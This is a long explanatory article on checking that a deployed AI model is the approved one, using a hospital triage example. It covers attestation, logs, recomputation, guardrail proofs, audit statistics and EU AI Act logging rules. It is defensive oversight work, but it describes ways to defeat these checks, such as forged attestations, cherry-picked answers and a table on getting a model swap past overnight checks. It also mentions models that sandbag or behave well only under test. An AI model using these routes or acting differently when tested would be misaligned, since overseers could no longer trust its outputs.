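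Storage would add little to the cost of a large data centre. For one with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the prover would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, and the verifier up to 200 petabytes of hashes. The prover's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. These worst-case figures assume a separate packet and a separate hash for every token. The hospital's traffic would fit on a memory stick, but the company would have to keep every patient's message for as long as anyone might challenge it, and a thief could steal them all at once.

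Nobody has built the complete system and let experts attack it, though many of its parts have a good record. The German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to timestamp trades, and researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration device in a few months. But their simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, and Cankaya published his design as a working draft so that specialists could find its mistakes. The taps have a clean record mostly because nobody has had one to attack, while TEEs have a worse reputation partly because researchers can buy them and have attacked them for years.

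### Where the vendor is trusted

TEEs are still useful. TEE.fail requires someone to open a server, so it doesn't help an intruder or administrator who has only remote access. The attack is also hard to hide. In a large cloud provider's building, the attacker would have to get the equipment past guards and identity checks, attach it to a running server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know about it, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out, and any of them could report it.

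Gloria Z argues that TEEs also have a commercial advantage. AI companies already use them because customers will pay for privacy, so a regulator would not have to ask companies to install new equipment. An auditor could request the same attestation as any customer. The attested program could also apply safety filters and keep an audit log without anyone reading the patients' messages. She expects continued attacks and repairs to make the technology stronger, as they did for other security software.

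She considers the vendor's keys a harder problem, because anyone who controls the certifying keys of Intel, AMD or Nvidia could forge reports without touching a server. Two rival governments are unlikely to accept that risk if every vendor is headquartered in one of the two countries. They also have to assume the prover can open its own machines.

The hospital and its supplier, by contrast, have little reason to think that Intel would forge a report about a triage service, and both already trust its processors with patient records. The main remaining danger is the supplier's physical access to the machines. The hospital could largely remove this danger by requiring the supplier to rent machines from a cloud provider that signs a statement of where they are located. The role specification would then have to name the accepted cloud provider as well as the approved software.

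## Is the right model still doing the right job?

Suppose the supplier rents its servers from a cloud provider that vouches for the building, and the attested hash of the weights matches the board's list every morning. The labels can still go wrong, because they depend on more than the weights. Someone could add "if in doubt, choose routine" to the system prompt. A new version of the labelling tool could drop some emergencies before they reach the nurses' queue. Or the hospital could open a maternity clinic and start receiving messages unlike any the board tested.

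### A prompt change at 3:15 in the morning

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball or video games. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer about white farmers, according to the Associated Press article *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics* (2025). She concluded that someone had hard-coded the reply, because chatbot answers usually vary and Grok's kept making nearly the same points.

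xAI confirmed this the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised stricter checks, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A hash of Grok's weights would presumably have matched throughout.

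Publishing the instructions lets outsiders read them, object to them and see when they change, but not confirm that the running service uses the published text. This mattered in a second failure two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", according to NDTV's *We deeply apologise*. Engineers ran experiments to find the responsible lines in the instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that this line doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

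Even an up-to-date copy of the prompt may be incomplete. GitHub lists the main language of xAI's prompt repository as Jinja, a language for writing templates with blanks that a program fills in later. If the hospital's prompt had a blank for "today's special instructions", a hash of the template would still match no matter what the company put there.

Many companies publish nothing about their system prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no transparency from Google DeepMind or Meta about the prompts of their leading systems, but credited xAI with regular releases. Willison (2026) wrote the following April that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish its chat systems' prompts, so observers disagree about whether xAI counts as publishing its prompts.

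Attestation can show whether the running prompt matches the published one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a public agency that scores grant applications with AI. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and serving software, and puts the list in a public log. An independent verifier then compares each attestation with the list. The agency can't change the definition of "correct" afterwards without detection, and the next attestation would reveal an edit to the template, provided the software reloads and measures the template when it changes.

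A supplier that buys its model through a large cloud service may not be able to offer attested inference. When Ansari surveyed the market in 2026, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered it through its API, although both companies sell the underlying confidential machines. The hospital's supplier could rent one of those machines and run the open model itself.

### What does a matching hash promise?

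Long before language models, the security paper *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) objected that attestation certifies only which program is running, while a verifier wants to know whether that program obeys some policy. The verifier then has to take the vendor's word that the program behaves well. The paper also noted that updates make attestation hard to manage. If users can install any combination of ten patches, there are 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the program, each with its own hash, and somebody has to keep the list of acceptable ones.

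Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed attesting to the property that the verifier cares about. A trusted third party examines a configuration and signs a certificate that it has a property, such as keeping patient data separate from other customers' data. The server proves that it has a certified configuration, and the verifier doesn't need to know which one. They proposed this partly because they feared that large vendors would use ordinary attestation to shut out alternatives such as Linux. The hospital would benefit because the company could install a security update as soon as a testing laboratory had certified it, without waiting for the safety board to approve another hash.

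Someone still has to establish that the configuration has the property, as Sadeghi and Stüble accept. They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to derive such properties from a configuration automatically, and they leave the evaluation out of their paper. Both sides have to trust the third party completely. The third party also has to withdraw certificates when someone finds a new flaw, which is awkward once thousands of machines rely on them. The proposal therefore moves the difficult work of establishing the property from the hospital to the laboratory, which is useful if the laboratory can do it well.

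Haldar and colleagues wanted to replace some of this vouching with checks. In their design, ordinary attestation covers a trusted virtual machine, which runs other programs under its control. The verifier sends a test to the virtual machine, which runs it on the program in question and signs the result. They built a prototype for a file-sharing network, where a dishonest participant could claim to have a file it didn't. The virtual machine checked each claim against the disk, and any slowdown over 5,000 messages was too small to measure.

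A program can't look up whether "my chest feels tight" is an emergency the way it can look up whether a file exists, so for a language model the signed result has to be a score on examples that people have already judged.

### A test score that travels with the model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to produce such a score when the model's provider and the auditor don't trust each other. The test runs inside a TEE:

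1. The auditor and the provider each check the TEE's attestation and then upload their secrets in encrypted form. The auditor sends the test questions and scoring code, and the provider sends the weights.
2. The TEE runs the test and produces one overall result.
3. It signs the result together with hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and publishes the signed statement in a public log.
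4. Later, a TEE that serves users loads a model and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops.
5. Each user receives, along with the answer, a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the test result.

The provider can't train the model on questions it has never seen, and the auditor can't copy the weights. If the safety board used its 2,000 sorted messages as the test, every label in the nurses' queue could carry proof that it came from a model that had caught at least 98% of the emergencies in those messages. The board would have to include the system prompt in what the TEE measures, both for the test and for live work, because a score obtained with one prompt is weak evidence of how the same weights perform with another.

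Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Because these enclaves can't use a GPU, the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take nearly two minutes, compared with one second on a GPU. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The team expects a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

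Memory limits also meant compressing the model to 4 bits. The compressed version answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU, although some of the gap comes from a different context size. The protocol allows a provider to test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. The hospital should refuse this arrangement, because the record doesn't make the two versions behave alike, and the board approved a 16-bit model based on a 16-bit model's results.

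*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes attested evaluations run on an Nvidia H100 together with an Intel confidential virtual machine. The signed statement covers the hashes of the model, its tokenizer, the test data and the score, along with the GPU's own attestation. The paper reports less than 11% overhead for common operations compared with the same confidential machine without the extra measurements, so the figure leaves out the overhead of confidential computing itself. It also does not cover physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which would let a supplier with access to the hardware sign any score it liked.

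A signed answer can also mislead if the model picks words at random. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that the signature ties one answer to one attested machine but doesn't show that the model would give that answer again. A provider could therefore ask the model five times and send only the answer it preferred, with a valid signature. The hospital's model runs at temperature 0, so its answers would vary little between runs.

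### Proof that a filter ran

Some parts of a role are easier to enforce from outside the model. One way to do this is with a guardrail, a program that checks what an AI system writes or does and blocks whatever breaks its rules. Users of an online agent can't normally tell whether its developer has switched the guardrail on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves the guardrail is on, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

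The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. A trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the wrapper and the guardrail as it loads them. The agent and its private prompts are loaded afterwards and not measured, which keeps them secret. When a user asks for proof, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and the response. The user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the signed one.

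The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Verification correctly failed in all 210 simulated attacks that altered the guardrail's code, the signed document or the response. Running in the TEE made the agent and its guardrails 34% slower on average, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. Over a year, that is about $1,700 instead of $90, an increase a hospital could easily afford.

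The paper warns against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the team's tests, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. The proof is equally valid when the guardrail misses something. Since the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful content against it until some gets through. And if the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin, Duan and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts and other text that can't execute.

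The proof is more useful when the guardrail's job is easier. Deciding whether a message is harmful requires judgement, and guardrails often get it wrong. The hospital's filter only has to reject anything except the three labels, which takes a few lines of code that anyone can check. Proving that this filter handled every output would come close to proving that the model sent no advice to patients through the queue. But the filter can't catch a wrong label, because it accepts "routine" even when the patient is having a heart attack.

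### How many labels does a test need?

To check whether the labels are right, the hospital has to compare some of them with nurses' judgement. It could take a random sample of recent messages, have a nurse sort each one without seeing the model's label, and count the disagreements.

Suppose the model was 95% accurate when the board approved it, and the hospital wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 92%. It accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants a power of 80%. The number of labelled cases it needs is approximately

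n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is 0.95 and p₁ is 0.92. The constants come from the normal distribution: 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 to the 80% power. The result is about 380 cases. In a sample of that size, a model that is still 95% accurate makes 19 errors on average, and one that has dropped to 92% makes about 30. The hospital would raise the alarm at 27.

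If a nurse needs a minute per message, this takes a little over six hours. Smaller changes take far more work to detect. Detecting a one-point fall, to 94%, requires about 3,100 cases, or all the hospital's messages for three days.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for this hospital, because if 2% of messages are emergencies, a model that missed every one would lose only about two points. The role specification sets a separate requirement for emergencies, so the hospital should test that separately. By the same formula, the hospital needs about 190 emergencies to detect a fall from 98% to 95% in the share the model catches. At 20 a day, collecting them takes nine or ten days, and someone has to sort all of the roughly 9,500 messages to find them.

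Nurses eventually open every message, so the hospital could ask them to record the level each one should have had. This would take a few seconds per message and produce a thousand judgements a day. But a nurse who has just seen the label "routine" may be inclined to agree with it, so the hospital would still need nurses to sort a smaller sample without seeing the labels. It should also have two nurses sort some of the same messages. If they disagree on 5% of them, a measured accuracy of 95% may be the best any model could get.

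If the hospital repeats the test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm grows, so the hospital has reason to label more cases after a first alarm before switching the service off.

The hospital can check its own procedure by slipping some deliberately wrong labels into the blind sample and seeing how many the nurses catch. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tested an AI auditor in a similar way. The researchers planted flaws in clinical prediction models and had GPT-6 Astra look for them. It had no patient records and saw only the models' predictions for inputs it made up.

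### The patients change and the model doesn't

A score describes a model's performance on a particular mix of cases. Suppose the model is right about 96% of general messages and 76% of messages about medicines. When medicines account for 5% of messages, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 76% = 95%. If the hospital opens a clinic for patients on complicated drug treatments and the share of messages about medicines rises to 20%, overall accuracy falls to 92%. The model is as good at each kind of message as before, and every hash and attested test score is still valid.

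The hospital can anticipate this kind of fall if it keeps separate results for each kind of message, because it then only has to count how many of each arrive and recalculate the average. It can't do this with an attested result that gives only one overall number, as in Attestable Audits, so the board should ask for a score for each kind of message.

Recalculation doesn't help when the correct answers change. After the hospital started prescribing the drug that makes stomach pain a warning sign, some of the 2,000 test messages were mislabeled in the answer key. A model that hadn't learned about the drug would keep its old score on this test, while one that had would score lower. Someone has to notice the change and relabel the messages.

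### Tests that look like tests

A fixed test has a further weakness if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, but a model that behaves well only in evaluations would be worse for a hospital. Attestation can't expose either problem, because the same weights, with the same hash, produce both kinds of behaviour. The TEE would sign an accurate test score even if the model behaved differently in use.

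A model sorting patient messages may do better on the test than in real use simply because the test is easier. This could happen if the board's 2,000 messages are all neatly written, while real patients' messages contain typing errors and half-finished sentences. Nothing suggests that the model would perform differently on purpose.

Drawing the sample after the model has labelled the messages largely solves the problem. If the hospital picks 380 of yesterday's messages at random this morning, neither the model nor the company could have treated them differently, because nobody knew yesterday which ones would be picked. The company also can't correct the labels, because they are already in the hospital's own queue.

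The main drawback is that the hospital can only check cases that happen to come in. An emergency that arrives twice a year will almost never be in the sample, so the board still needs some staged messages to test how the system handles such cases.

### The role specification, clause by clause

A measurement is most useful when it refers to a particular claim. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a security engineer's post on Unmitigated Risk about the authorities that certify websites, argues that measuring one large undivided program proves almost nothing, because nobody has said what the verifier should conclude from the measurement. The hospital's board can avoid this problem by deciding how to check each clause of its specification.

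| Clause | Main way to check it | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the weights, at 16-bit precision | Hash | Whether the software compresses them after hashing |
| One version of the serving code, including the router | Hash | Whether the code does what the board thinks it does |
| The 400-word system prompt | Hash of the complete text the model receives | Whether its definitions of the three levels are still right |
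| One tool, which writes labels to the queue | Hash of the tool's code and settings; log of its calls | Whether the system has another way to reach patients |
| Temperature 0, no substitute model | Hash of the settings; recomputation of sampled labels | Whether a mismatch is a fault or a breach |
| Messages in English from adult patients | Log, checked against the language and the age on the account | Whether a mother is writing about her child from her own account |
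| One label per message, no text to patients | Log in the hospital's own queue; hash of the filter | Whether patients have received replies by some other route |
| At least 98% of emergencies caught | Test on live messages, plus staged rare cases | What counts as an emergency |
| At most 10% of routine messages labelled as emergencies | Test on live messages | Whether nurses can cope with the extra alarms |

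The first five rows mostly cover what the company installed, and machines can check them every day at little cost. A change in any of them should trigger a rerun of the board's test, because a hash shows that the prompt has changed but not whether the new wording is better. Checking the two performance clauses takes nurses' time, however good the cryptography is.

The table doesn't cover whether the board asked for the right things. The same post points out that an auditor still has to judge whether a published policy is sensible, even when a machine can prove that it followed the policy. Suppose the number of emergencies doubles from 20 to 40 a day. A model that still catches 98% of them now misses about 24 a month instead of 12. It still meets every clause of its specification, but the board has to decide whether 24 misses a month is too many.

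## When is hardware the better choice, and when software?

The hospital's board has decided which clauses to check, but it can't afford every kind of evidence for each one. The main approaches differ in what they show, what the hospital must trust, and how someone could get past them.

| Approach | What it shows | What the verifier must trust | Who can use it | Running cost | What defeats it | Works on existing machines? |
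|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since an outsider received the hash | The program that wrote the entries, and an outside holder of the hashes | Anyone who receives the hashes | Microseconds and about 512 bytes per event | False or missing entries | Yes, after a software update |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded the approved software and weights | The chipmaker, whoever guards the machine, and whoever reviewed the code | Anyone with a list of approved measurements | Some slowdown (34% in one test of an agent) | A stolen key, or a change after loading | Only with suitable processors |
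| Recomputation | The approved model gives the same output | The verifier's own machine, and the record of inputs | Anyone with the weights, or an auditor who has them | One extra run per checked output | False outputs outside the sample | Yes, if both sides use similar hardware and software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this output | The mathematics and the proof software | Anyone, even without the weights | About 11 to 17 seconds of GPU time per patient message | A flaw in the proof system | Yes, after engineers translate the model into exact arithmetic |
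| Black-box test | The answers fit the approved model's usual pattern | The reference answers, and that the provider treats tests like other requests | Any customer | Less than $0.16 in fees for 200 requests | Rare substitution, or a provider that recognises tests | Yes, with nothing to install |
| Network tap | The prover's records match the traffic in the cable | Simple optical parts, each side's own devices, and the guards | Anyone allowed to fit equipment in the building | Mostly storage, under 1% of a large data centre's cost | Traffic by another route, or an undeclared site | Probably, but nobody has built a complete system |

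Hardware is most useful when the supplier controls every program on the server, because the supplier could alter any software check that runs there. Hardware can also help show which copy of a model is answering. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can run many copies at once, so telling them apart requires a link to a particular chip. Hardware can also stop a bad label before a nurse relies on it, because the queue can reject any label without a valid signature.

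Software is the better choice when the hospital has its own copy of the weights and the messages. A rerun on the hospital's machine doesn't depend on the supplier's chips. Software is also easier to repair. An update can fix a flaw in the hospital's comparison program, whereas Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the TEE.fail vulnerability in processors they have already sold.

### Most designs need both

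A log is harder to tamper with when a chip holds the key that seals its entries, because the company can't copy the key and use it to rewrite entries. If the chip also counts the entries, it won't seal a second version of the same entry, though it would still seal a false entry the first time.

Attestation depends just as much on software, because an approved hash is only as reliable as the review that approved it. Gloria Z points out that published source code is little help unless an auditor can confirm that it produced the program on the server. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source and get an identical file, but the developers have to specify the exact version of every tool and library, and few do. A common alternative is to have an outside build service, such as GitHub Actions, sign a statement of what it built, but the hospital then has to trust that service too.

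The chips also run their own software, which attackers can exploit without opening the server. Gloria Z cites PlunderVolt, an attack that used a software control for the processor's voltage to cause calculation errors and leak keys. Chipmakers can patch flaws like this.

The hospital should ask whether a second check would fail for the same reason as the first. A log and a security chip that rely on the same loading program can fail together, but a rerun at the hospital would still expose the wrong labels. Gloria Z similarly argues for combining attestation with random challenges, recomputation, and measurements of power and network traffic, because anyone cheating would have to keep all of them consistent.

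### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

In September 2026, Ansari rated six ways of monitoring AI systems in use, seven ways of verifying them and seven ways of restricting them. The scale has four levels:

- **Currently deployable:** a major provider has the commercial technology in production.
- **Near-term:** the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up.
- **Requires R&D:** key parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
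- **Speculative:** the idea has no production-stage implementation.

Ansari examined product documentation from May 2026, covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail and Amazon's Bedrock more briefly. Ansari rated fifteen mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring R&D and one as speculative. "Currently deployable" means that commercial components are in use, even if nobody has assembled them into something a regulator could rely on.

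The seven verification ratings show how much this matters.

| Verification mechanism | Rating | What the vendors offered |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of a model running in a TEE | Near-term | Confidential machines for rent, but no attestation through the model APIs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of outputs | Requires R&D | Nothing |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Nothing |
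| Signed tool calls and agent traces | Currently deployable | Signatures from Anthropic and Google that outsiders can't use as independent proof |
| Reports of capability tests | Currently deployable | Test results without cryptographic signatures |
| Records of retrieved documents and citations | Currently deployable | Citations that the model writes, in logs that aren't tamper-evident |
| Readable chain of thought | Currently deployable | Reasoning, sometimes only in summary, that may not reflect how the model reached its answer |

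The first three would best help the hospital find out which model produced a label. The other four are available as products but provide much weaker evidence of which model ran.

Two of the lower ratings may be too pessimistic for this hospital. Its supplier can rent a confidential machine and build the signing into its own program, so the hospital doesn't need a certificate from a large vendor's API. Jin, Duan and colleagues did much the same when they signed requests and responses to prove that a guardrail had run. Ansari also considers zero-knowledge proofs orders of magnitude too slow for commercial use with the most advanced models, but *Sable*'s proving times look practical for a thousand short messages a day.

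One person assigned all the ratings. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five. The second rater was one level more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and readable chain of thought. Agreement measured by weighted kappa, which treats near misses leniently, was 0.74, and the unweighted kappa was 0.53. On both measures, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven items are too few for a precise estimate, and using the second rater's ratings for both disagreements would reduce the fifteen to thirteen.

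Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles. The role closest to the hospital's supplier is the deployer, which runs the model for others. Against a highly capable state in this role, attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits gave partial protection, and seventeen mechanisms were inadequate. Most of the mechanisms rely on a cooperative platform, and a state can avoid the platforms by running the model on its own machines.

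Only attestation and signed tool calls were rated adequate against a deployer of medium capability. The rating for attestation looks generous, because anyone who owns the server can carry out TEE.fail cheaply. Signed tool calls wouldn't help much if the supplier held the signing key. Oddly, attestation is also rated adequate against the medium deployer but not against the weakest one. The hospital should therefore treat individual ratings as rough judgements.

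### A design for each verifier

The **company's own auditor** can do most of its checking in software. The likely problems are faults and colleagues with administrator rights, and the auditor can already open the servers. A tamper-evident log would protect earlier entries from those colleagues if the company sent its hashes to the hospital every minute. The auditor should also rerun a random sample of live requests, with the outputs collected after routing, which could reveal a routing fault like Anthropic's.

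For the **hospital**, the best combination is to rerun the model on its own machine and have an attested program sign each label. The signature stops most wrong labels before they reach a nurse, and the rerun catches many that get through. If the model were secret, the hospital would have to replace its rerun with an auditor's or with zero-knowledge proofs. Black-box tests would be easy to add, but they would be weak evidence on their own because the service returns so little text.

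The **regulator** oversees many suppliers and may have to investigate a label years later. It needs evidence it can check without having watched the system at the time, so it should collect the log roots as they appear and require signatures that anyone can verify. It could also have one laboratory review each supplier's software on behalf of all that supplier's customers, and use its legal powers to obtain records for a rerun.

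A **rival state** should choose network taps, random recomputation in a closed facility, and guards around the building, because attestation would require it to trust both the chipmakers and the prover's handling of the servers. If the state mainly fears that the prover will abandon the agreement, it would also want sealed enclosures that disable the chips. The complete tap system is still a proposal, so this protection isn't available yet.

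### The hospital's complete system

Suppose the hospital and its supplier agree on the following design:

1. The portal keeps a numbered copy of every message, and the nurses' queue keeps every label.
2. The company runs the model in a confidential virtual machine with an attested GPU. It rents both from a cloud provider that signs a statement of where they are.
3. One measured software image contains the router, the serving code, the system prompt, the settings, the hashes of the weights and a filter that accepts only the three labels.
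4. The portal checks the image's attestation, then sends messages over an encrypted connection that ends inside the image.
5. The image signs each label together with a hash of the message. The queue accepts only labels with a valid signature, and nurses read the remaining messages unsorted.
6. The image keeps a hash-chained log and sends its root to the hospital and the regulator every minute.
7. At 07:00 each day, the hospital reruns the previous 24 hours of messages through its own copy of the approved model and compares the labels.
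8. Each month, nurses sort 380 randomly chosen messages without seeing the labels. They also test separately for missed emergencies, with staged messages for rare ones.

The rerun can cover every message because it takes little computing. If the model has 32 billion parameters and each message with its instructions comes to 700 tokens, a day's 1,000 messages take about 2 × 32 billion × 700,000, or 4.5 × 10^16, operations. A GPU that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 45 seconds at full speed, and realistically a few minutes. The hospital still has a reason to pay the company, because sorting messages as they arrive requires a GPU that is ready all day and engineers on call. The nurses' time would probably cost the hospital more than the computing.

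This design has no network tap, because the portal and the queue already record both ends of the exchange. It doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs either, since the hospital has the weights.

### The 02:00 replacement in the complete system

At 02:00, someone at the company tries to replace the approved model with a cheaper one. How quickly the hospital finds out depends on the verification method.

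| How the cheaper model gets in | What exposes it | When | What the cheat would need to get past this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weight file and restarts the server | The loader finds that the hash doesn't match | Before the model labels anything | A loader that accepts the new file |
| Someone also changes the list of approved hashes | The image's measurement changes, and the portal rejects it | When the portal reconnects | A forged attestation |
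| Another server sends labels to the queue | The labels have no valid signature | At the first label, say at 02:03 | The signing key, or control of the queue |
| An intruder overwrites the weights in memory | The hospital's rerun gives different labels | Soon after 07:00 | Control of the hospital's records or its rerun |
| Someone forges an attestation with a stolen chip key | The hospital's rerun gives different labels | Soon after 07:00 | Control of the hospital's records or its rerun |

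The last two methods get past every overnight check because the signatures are valid and the log's hash chain is intact, but the labels come from the wrong model. If 100 messages arrive between 02:00 and 07:00 and the two models agree on 95% of them, the rerun would show five differences on average. If rounding causes at most one difference on a night without a switch, the hospital could raise the alarm at two and would have about a 96% chance of detecting the switch.

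That could still be too late for a patient whose emergency the cheaper model labelled routine at 02:03. An hourly rerun would shorten the delay to about an hour. The hospital should also have a nurse look at every message that gets a more urgent label in the rerun, because an intruder could falsify a single label without reaching the alarm threshold.

A dishonest operator who controlled all of the company's servers still couldn't reliably hide the switch. The operator would have to return the labels that the approved model gives, which would normally mean running that model and losing the savings. Otherwise, the operator would have to tamper with the portal's messages, the queue's labels or the rerun, all of which belong to the hospital. An accomplice there could change a label in the queue's records, but the label would then not match the company's log, whose root the regulator received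 within a minute. Hiding the switch would therefore require people in both organisations to work together, and they would have to either act very quickly or get help from the regulator.

None of these checks would detect that stomach pain had become a warning sign, so the hospital would have to rely on its nurses' monthly sample for that.

### What the law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. The Act would call the company the provider and the hospital the deployer.

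Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose, so replacing the model at 02:00 could well qualify.

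artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* covers the company's duty to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for logs under the hospital's control. It also requires the hospital to monitor the system, and to suspend it and inform the company and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. A large mismatch in the morning rerun might trigger that duty.

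None of the three articles mentions hashes, outside copies or any other way to detect tampering. A regulator could argue that Article 12's "level of traceability" implies some protection, but a company could probably meet the wording with a text file that its administrators can edit. Logs kept for only six months would also be gone by the time a patient sued ten years later.

Two draft standards fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) covers what a system should log and has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) builds on it for the EU and includes clauses on log protection and on events that may indicate a substantial modification. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither was final. Once the EU formally adopts the European standard, companies that follow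 it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

The clause-by-clause summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, describes rules on who may read, write or delete logs, along with secure backups. These controls make tampering harder, but someone with permission to delete an entry could still do so without leaving a trace. The summary mentions no hash chains or outside witnesses. It says the logging component can be software, hardware or a mixture, so a company would be free to keep the log's key in a chip.

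*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The hospital's log would need to include when a nurse opened each message and whether she changed its label. If the hospital also wants the log to be tamper-evident and kept for longer than six months, it should put both requirements in its contract with the company.
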